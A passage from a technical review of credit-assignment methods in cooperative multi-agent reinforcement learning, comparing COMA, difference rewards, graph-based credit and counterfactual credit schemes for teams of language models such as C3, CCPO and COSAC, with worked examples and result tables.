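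COMA was again among the weakest. In the seven foraging tasks it never scored above 0.03 out of 1, while MAA2C reached at least 0.52 in six of them. COMA was competitive in a task where agents spread out over landmarks, scoring −2,003 with five agents, between MAA2C's −2,313 and MAPPO's −1,910.

The StarCraft ranking did not carry over to other tasks for value decomposition either. With eight agents foraging on a 25 × 25 grid, QMIX scored 0.02 and MAA2C scored 0.52. QMIX also took longer to train, averaging 46 hours in the warehouse tasks compared with nine for COMA and MAA2C, because replaying old episodes takes computation.

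COMA did poorly on every StarCraft task in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers the original benchmark and its harder successor. The paper cites relative overgeneralisation, in which agents avoid an action that is rewarded only if their teammates cooperate, as a possible cause. The earlier game with payoffs of 8 and −12 has this structure.

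*Coordination Matters* (2026) evaluates independent learners, value decomposition and several actor-critic methods, but neither COMA nor difference rewards. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) includes COMA, but its agents have partly conflicting interests, so it does not test learning from a shared team reward. Moghaddasi's 2026 wildfire benchmark is more informative because it uses the same learner for both difference rewards and a COMA-style critic.

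### Leaving out rewards an agent could not have affected

Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, look for a signal that is less noisy than the team reward but, unlike individual rewards, accounts for an agent's effect on its teammates. They assume that the environment provides each agent's own reward and that the team reward is the sum of these rewards.

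Their method gives an agent credit for a teammate's rewards only from the moment its action could first have affected that teammate. It represents the possible effects as a dependence graph, with an arrow from agent j to agent i whenever j's state or action can influence i's next state. Effects can also pass through other agents over several steps. The credit for agent j's action is

G_j = Σ_i Σ_(k ≥ T_ji) γ^k r_i,k,

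where r_i,k is agent i's reward k steps after the action and T_ji is the number of steps before the action can reach agent i. T_ji is 0 for the agent itself and infinite for a teammate it never reaches.

Suppose ten drones fly for 20 more steps, and each drone's reward varies independently with variance σ² at every step. The team's undiscounted return has a variance of 200σ². If drone 1 can affect only drone 2, and not for the next five steps, its credit sums 20 of its own rewards and 15 of drone 2's, for a variance of 35σ².

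Le and Ta prove that leaving out the earlier rewards does not change the average policy-gradient update, because drone 1's action could not have influenced them. The method also handles the two doors correctly. Opening door A changes where the teammates can go, so their 10 points stay in drone 1's credit. Computing this credit requires individual rewards and the graph, but not the counterfactual outcome that a difference reward needs.

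The basic version assumes that an agent's reward depends only on its own state and action. This assumption fails when two drones are at the same site, and the method then needs another graph that records whose actions affect whose rewards. With N agents, Le and Ta's upper bound on the experience needed is up to N times lower than the bound for training on the team reward. The advantage disappears when every agent quickly affects every other.

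When the graph is unknown, the method learns one. One network predicts agent j's action from j's own state, and a second also uses agent i's state before and after the action. If the second prediction is much more certain, j's action has probably affected i. The program draws an arrow if the second prediction's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is less than 90% of the first's. For example, an even choice among five actions has an entropy of 1.61. If the extra information lowers it to 1.2, the ratio is 0.75 and the program draws the arrow. Because the learned graph can be wrong, the program gives the rewards of unconnected teammates 5% of their normal weight instead of discarding them.

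Le and Ta trained MAPPO and independent PPO on individual rewards, the team reward and the graph-based credit, with the same settings for all three. The additional networks only build the graph and provide no input to the policies. The table shows the mean of the middle half of the scores over six foraging tasks.

| Learner | Individual rewards | Team reward | Graph-based credit |
|---|---|---|---|
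| Independent PPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The results depended on how each task rewarded agents. In three tasks, agents earned points in proportion to their contribution, and individual rewards worked better than the team reward. In the other three, collecting the food took at least two agents but only one of them received the reward, and agents trained on individual rewards failed to learn two of these tasks. The graph-based credit was competitive in all six.

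In another test, agents had to cover landmarks and the program was given the true graph. The method's advantage over learning from the team reward grew with team size. Le and Ta added random noise to each agent's reward in this test, which favours any method that filters out teammates' rewards. In six SMAClite battles, the learned graph brought no general improvement. Le and Ta suggest that the method may fail where an agent's state affects its teammates more than its actions do, because the networks detect only traces of actions.

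### The studies side by side

The table shows learning speed, performance after a fixed amount of training, and differences between runs. "Credit only" means the comparison changed the reward or credit signal but kept the same learner. A dash means there is no comparable result.

| Study and task | Agents | Runs | What changed | Speed or result at the budget | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
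| Wolpert and colleagues, bar problem | 168 | 50 | Credit only | Team reward took over 30 times as long as difference rewards | – |
| Tumer and Agogino, air traffic | 20 | 30 | Credit only, equal simulator runs | Exact difference rewards −277.0, team reward −412.6 | – |
| Devlin and colleagues, beach problem | 100 | 30 | Credit only | Hand-written potential made difference rewards 23.8 times as fast | – |
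| Castellini and colleagues, rover grid | 3 to 8 | 30 | Credit only, for independent REINFORCE | Difference rewards best at every team size | – |
| Moghaddasi, wildfire | 8 | 8 | Credit only, extra simulation not counted | Burn score 20.9% with difference rewards, 26.6% with the team reward | Difference rewards ahead in all eight seed pairs |
| Foerster and colleagues, StarCraft | 3 to 5 | 35 | COMA's baseline only | 4 to 10 more wins per 100 battles | Intervals overlapped in three of four battles |
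| Shao and colleagues, Pig Chase | – | – | Credit only, with DQN | Counterfactual reward learned faster | – |
| Le and Ta, foraging | 2 to 4 | – | Credit only | 0.89 with the graph, 0.68 with the team reward (independent PPO) | – |
| Urgun and Gungor, Overcooked | 2 | 5 | Only who received the bonus | About 68 with shared credit, 0.4 without | Shared credit ahead in every seed |
| Arjona-Medina and colleagues, Atari | 1 | 3 | Redistributed rewards added to PPO | Faster in 32 of 52 games | – |
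| Bonyadi and colleagues, Atari | 1 | – | Backfill and an end-of-episode penalty | DQN improved in 26 of 30 games | – |
| Bredell and colleagues, simplified Hanabi | 2 | 20 | Reward and stored next state | 4.98 out of 5, against 0.88 for DQN | Smallest with the new reward |
| Rashid and colleagues, StarCraft | 2 to 27 | 5 | Whole algorithm | QMIX won 65.3% and COMA 17.5% on average | – |
| Papoudakis and colleagues, 25 tasks | 2 to 10 | 5 | Whole algorithm, tuned | COMA below MAA2C in 19 tasks | COMA's results varied widely in some tasks |
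| Papadopoulos and colleagues, 21 tasks | 2 or more | 5 | Whole algorithm, default settings | COMA among the weakest | COMA's results varied widely in one ball-pushing task |

The gains from exact difference rewards are the most likely to come from the reward alone. They appear in the bar problem, air traffic, the rover grid and the wildfires, with learners ranging from a simple table to MAPPO. In all four, a formula or simulator supplied the counterfactual outcome. But the gains depend on the task, and purely individual rewards did better on the large grid of Devlin and colleagues.

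The evidence for counterfactual methods is much weaker when a critic has to learn the counterfactual. In COMA's original test, changing only the baseline gave a modest gain. On a wildfire task, Moghaddasi's COMA-style critic did no better than the team reward. The large benchmarks compare whole algorithms, so they cannot isolate the effect of the counterfactual, but COMA did worse than MAA2C in them, which suggests that its kind of critic is hard to train.

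Other gains could have come from a different change, such as the new next state in Bredell and colleagues' tests, the penalty that Bonyadi and colleagues added, or QMIX's replay memory.

### Sample efficiency and stability

Most of these studies report scores after a fixed amount of training, which depend on both how fast a method learns and how well it can eventually perform. The bar and beach studies measure speed more directly, as time to convergence. Urgun and Gungor report the average score over training separately from the final score, and Papoudakis and colleagues report average and maximum returns separately.

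Claims about sample efficiency also depend on whether the extra simulation is counted as experience. In air traffic, exact difference rewards beat the team reward even though Tumer and Agogino counted every simulator run. Moghaddasi did not count the extra simulated fire steps, so that comparison shows that agents learn more from each real step with difference rewards, but not that they need less simulation overall.

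There is much less evidence on stability. The results for CoRe (Shao and colleagues' counterfactual reward) and reward backfill concern learning speed and scores. Among the DQN studies in the table, only the one on credit-cognisant rewards reports both speed and spread, and either the new reward or the new next state could explain its results.

A small spread can also be misleading. COMA scored 0.02 ± 0.00 in two of the warehouse tasks of Papadopoulos and colleagues, but the agents had learned almost nothing. In their ball-pushing task, where COMA did learn, it scored 678 ± 324, compared with 991 ± 0.04 for MAA2C. Moghaddasi checked for frozen policies, which is more useful here than a standard deviation, and found that four of the eight policies trained on learned credit could no longer change.

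## Do counterfactual rewards help teams of language models?

Some teams now consist of language models that write to one another. In the simplest arrangement, one model plans a solution to a maths problem, and a second reads the problem and the plan and writes the answer. The team earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. This reward does not show whether the plan helped, because a good solver may succeed despite a bad plan. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of 56 core methods for assigning credit when training language models, treats dividing credit between agents as a separate category.

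In a team of language models, an agent's action is a whole message. A program can sample messages but not list them all, so Q-learning cannot take a maximum over every action, and COMA cannot average over every alternative. Training uses policy gradients instead. A common method, GRPO, samples several responses to the same problem and credits each with its reward minus the group's average. It needs neither a critic nor a replay memory. MAGRPO, a version for teams, gives every agent in a run the same credit.

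Counterfactuals are also easier to run when agents communicate in text. Replaying a drone's flight from a given moment requires a simulator that can return to that state, but if a team communicates only in writing, the program can return to any moment by restoring the text up to that point. The main drawback is that the later agents have to write new text for every counterfactual.

### Replacing one message

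Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use this in a method called C3. At a chosen point in a run, the program restores the text so far and samples n alternative messages from the agent whose turn it is. The later agents then finish the run c times for each alternative. Alternative j has an estimated value Q̂_j, the average reward of its c runs, and its credit is

A_j = Q̂_j − average of Q̂ over the other alternatives.

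Suppose the planner writes plans A and B, and the solver answers four times from each. Three answers based on plan A are right, and one based on plan B is. The estimated values are 0.75 and 0.25, so the plans get credits of 0.5 and −0.5. The same eight answers also provide the solver's credits. Under plan A, each right answer is compared with the other three, two of which are right, so its credit is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The wrong answer is compared with three right ones, so its credit is 0 − 1 = −1.

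C3 computes COMA's counterfactual advantage from sampled alternatives and real outcomes instead of a critic's estimates. It also avoids the two-door problem, because each run continues to the final reward before any subtraction. The solver reuses each plan, so the example takes ten messages instead of the sixteen that eight separate runs would take.

Chen and colleagues call the credit exact because no learned model comes between the message and the outcome. The credit still contains sampling noise, and the guarantee holds only if the saved text includes everything that affects the later agents, such as tool results, stored memories and decisions about who writes next. If part of the process is random, the program can draw it again, which adds noise but no bias. If an agent has changed something outside the record, such as a file on another computer, restoring the text does not undo that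 change, and the guarantee fails.

### When there is little to credit

If σ² is the variance of the reward for a given message, the noise in one credit has variance

σ² n² / [B(n − 1)],

where B = nc is the number of runs spent at that point. In the example, if the plans' true success rates are 75% and 25%, σ² is 0.1875 and the variance is 0.094. A credit that should be 0.5 is therefore typically off by about 0.3. The formula does not contain the number of agents, and in six workflows with 2 to 10 messages, the measured noise was within 10% of it.

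Credit is still harder to measure with more agents. A fixed budget of runs has to cover more messages, and eight runs spread over five messages leave fewer than two alternatives for each, too few to compare. The choice of message may also matter less. To test this, Chen and colleagues split each message's runs into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. With four alternatives and four runs each, the correlation for the first message was 0.64 in a two-agent chain, 0.16 in a three-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, so its wording hardly affects the answer.

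C3 was much better than a critic at ranking messages in the two-agent team. Chen and colleagues compared both with a reference based on 16 new runs per message. C3, using four runs per message, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on C3's runs reached 0.29, and it still did worse than C3 when trained on four times as much data. The critics in the FLARE wildfire simulator had a similar weakness.

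### Training with exact credit

Chen and colleagues then trained the two-agent team with C3, with MAGRPO's shared credit, and with MAPPO, which uses a critic. Each method used eight graded answers per training problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. The limit on message length is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Message limit | Models trained per method | Before training | MAPPO | Shared credit | C3 |
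|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 5 | – | 69.3 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| 2,048 tokens | 1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 89.5 |

At the 512-token limit, C3 led shared credit by 8.3 points, which is large compared with the spread between runs of under one point. But the untrained team did better at the longer limit than any trained team did at 512 tokens, so the methods may have differed partly in how well they taught the agents to fit a solution into 512 tokens. At the longer limit, C3 led MAPPO by 0.6 points on MATH500 and by 2.8 on a set of competition problems.

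The shared-credit score in the second row comes from a copy saved partway through training. By the end, that team's messages had grown to the maximum length and its score had fallen to 1.9%. C3 stayed stable and used 120 million training tokens, compared with 192 million for MAPPO and 214 million for shared credit.

### Removing a teammate

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* proposes CCPO, which is closer to the original difference reward. One agent, the Thinker, writes reasoning, and a second, the Solver, gives the answer. For each problem, the program samples four answers from the full team and four from the Solver alone. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the Solver's reward without help. The program cannot remove the Solver, because no other agent can give the answer. It rewards the Solver with a mixture of the team's score and the solo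 score, and puts more weight on the team's score when the Thinker has been helpful.

Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent's message measures the value of the agent's presence, whereas training needs the value of the particular message it wrote. Without the message, the later agents also receive a kind of input they never get in normal use. This shifts the credits of all the alternatives at that point by the same amount, and more samples do not remove the shift. But because the shift is equal, it does not change their order, and it works as a baseline that adds no bias to the average policy-gradient update. The CCPO paper proves this for any solo score that does not depend on the Thinker's text.

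The paper also argues that the subtraction can reduce noise, but it compares CCPO with an update that has no baseline. GRPO already subtracts the group's average, which removes the effect of the problem's difficulty. The Solver's solo answers are independent of the team's answers, so subtracting them removes no further noise and adds their own. If the Solver is right half the time with or without help, the variance of the Thinker's reward doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

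Suppose all four team answers are right, and the Solver alone is right twice. Under shared credit, each of the Thinker's texts gets 1 − 1 = 0, which is reasonable because nothing distinguishes them. Under CCPO, the differences are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Subtracting the group's average then gives two texts positive credit and two negative credit, only because of luck in the Solver's solo answers, which are unrelated to the texts. In a simulator, common random numbers solve this problem.

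The results are mixed. With GRPO, CCPO scored higher than shared credit in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and five sets of maths problems. It scored higher on MATH500 with every model, but by only 1.0 to 2.2 points, and a score near 60% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points from chance alone. With GSPO, a related training method, CCPO scored higher in seven comparisons, lower in five and the same in three. Each score comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra answers that shared credit did not get. Removing the Thinker after training lowered MATH500 scores by only 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the Thinker contributed little that could be credited.

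### A radiology team that did better with a shared reward

Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, trained four models to write reports on chest X-rays. Three describe the left, right and central regions, and the fourth combines their notes into the final report. All four learned from one reward that measures how well the report matches a radiologist's.

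To test counterfactual credit, the researchers removed one regional agent's notes, had the fourth agent write the report again, and gave the regional agent the original reward minus the reward for the new report. The fourth agent kept the shared reward. The table shows three measures of clinical accuracy, where higher is better, on two sets of X-rays. The last row shows results for a single model trained on the same task.

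| Training | MIMIC-CXR: RadGraph | MIMIC-CXR: CheXbert | MIMIC-CXR: GREEN | IU X-ray: RadGraph | IU X-ray: CheXbert | IU X-ray: GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team, shared reward | 0.316 | 0.556 | 0.398 | 0.365 | 0.516 | 0.659 |
| Team, counterfactual reward | 0.292 | 0.518 | 0.369 | 0.349 | 0.478 | 0.614 |
| Single model | 0.299 | 0.502 | 0.377 | 0.358 | 0.495 | 0.629 |

The shared reward also beat the counterfactual reward on all four measures of wording on both sets. On the IU X-ray set, the team with counterfactual rewards did worse than the single model on every measure.

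Baba and colleagues suggest that the counterfactual also measures how well the last agent handles missing notes. Suppose the full report scores 1.5. If the last agent works well without the left-region agent's notes and scores 1.4, the left-region agent gets a credit of 0.1. If the last agent handles their absence badly and scores 0.9, the credit is 0.6, although the left-region agent wrote the same notes both times.

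This explains why the size of the credit is unreliable, but probably not why training suffered. If the regional agents do not read each other's notes, the score without the left-region agent's notes cannot depend on what that agent wrote, so subtracting that score should not bias the agent's average update, just as it does not in CCPO. Extra noise from the rewritten report is a more likely cause. Replacing the notes with other notes from the same agent, as C3 would, should avoid the unfamiliar input, but the researchers did not test this.

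### Credit from a fitted reward model

Running counterfactuals becomes expensive when each reward requires a long test or a human judgement. In *COSAC* (2026), Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues reduce this cost for teams that act in a fixed order. They fit the team reward as a sum of one number φ_k per agent, using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the fitted numbers small. This resembles VDN, except that it splits the reward instead of the Q-value. Agent k's credit has two parts:

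credit = [φ_k of its action − its average φ_k] + Σ_(j>k) [average φ_j after this action − average φ_j overall].

The first part is the agent's direct effect. The second is its effect on later agents, which the program estimates by sampling what they would write next and scoring the samples with the fitted numbers.

Suppose plan A has a fitted value of 0.3 and plan B has 0.1, and the planner chooses each half the time. The solver's careful method has a value of 0.6 and its quick method 0.2. It uses the careful method 80% of the time after plan A and 40% of the time after plan B. The direct effect of plan A is its value minus the planner's average, 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The solver's average value is 0.52 after plan A and 0.44 overall, so the indirect effect is 0.08 and the total credit is 0.18.

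The regression needs a limited set of actions, so the program has to sort messages into categories. It sorted them by the answer each agent chose in a multiple-choice test, and by similarity of meaning in a coding test.

Deshmukh and colleagues first tested COSAC in small artificial games with four actions per agent, where they could calculate the correct credits. Every method got the same number of reward evaluations. The table shows regret, the normalised shortfall from the best possible reward during training, so lower is better.

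| Credit | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credit | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.273 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.102 |

Shared credit did best with two agents, and COSAC's lead grew from four agents upwards. C3 came last, although its credits were far more accurate than shared credit in a 16-agent team. In this test, C3 used part of its budget to evaluate rewards for counterfactuals, which left fewer updates. Chen and colleagues gave C3 the same number of graded answers as the other methods in their training runs, so the ranking depends on how a method uses its budget.

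COSAC also inherits VDN's weakness with actions that matter only in combination. In a game that rewarded two agents according to whether their choices had the same parity (both odd or both even), COSAC's regret was 0.144, worse than shared credit's 0.104. Adding a fitted number for every pair of actions lowered it to 0.084, but the number of combinations grows quickly with team size.

In small tests with language models, four agents answered ten science questions in turn, and the team earned more when they agreed on the right answer. COSAC's average reward over training was 0.721, compared with 0.663 for shared credit and 0.564 for C3. When the reward depended only on how many agents were right, shared credit finished slightly higher, at 0.922 against COSAC's 0.903.

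In the coding test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked on ten tasks, with three runs per task. COSAC's reward averaged 0.948 over training, compared with 0.867 for shared credit, but one task accounted for 81% of the gain. COSAC did better than shared credit on four tasks, worse on four and the same on two. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs, so COSAC's main benefit was faster learning.

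### Asking a model who contributed

In *MARS-RA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a multimodal model, which handles both images and text, to compare the camera views of two simulated robots at a time and decide which is contributing more to the team. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these comparisons into a score for each robot. If one robot wins three out of four comparisons against another, its score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Changes in the rescaled scores become potential-based shaping rewards, so poor judgments may slow learning but should not create new equilibria. The method runs no counterfactual, so it doesn't check whether the team would have done worse without the winning robot.

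*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a model's judgement, but for teams of language models. A critic model reads the whole episode and describes in words how each agent helped or harmed the result. Another model then uses these comments to rewrite the agents' instructions. LangMARL scored highest of eight methods on all 12 tests, which included maths, coding and Overcooked. However, the other methods also rewrote instructions differently or not at all, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from judging each agent's contribution.
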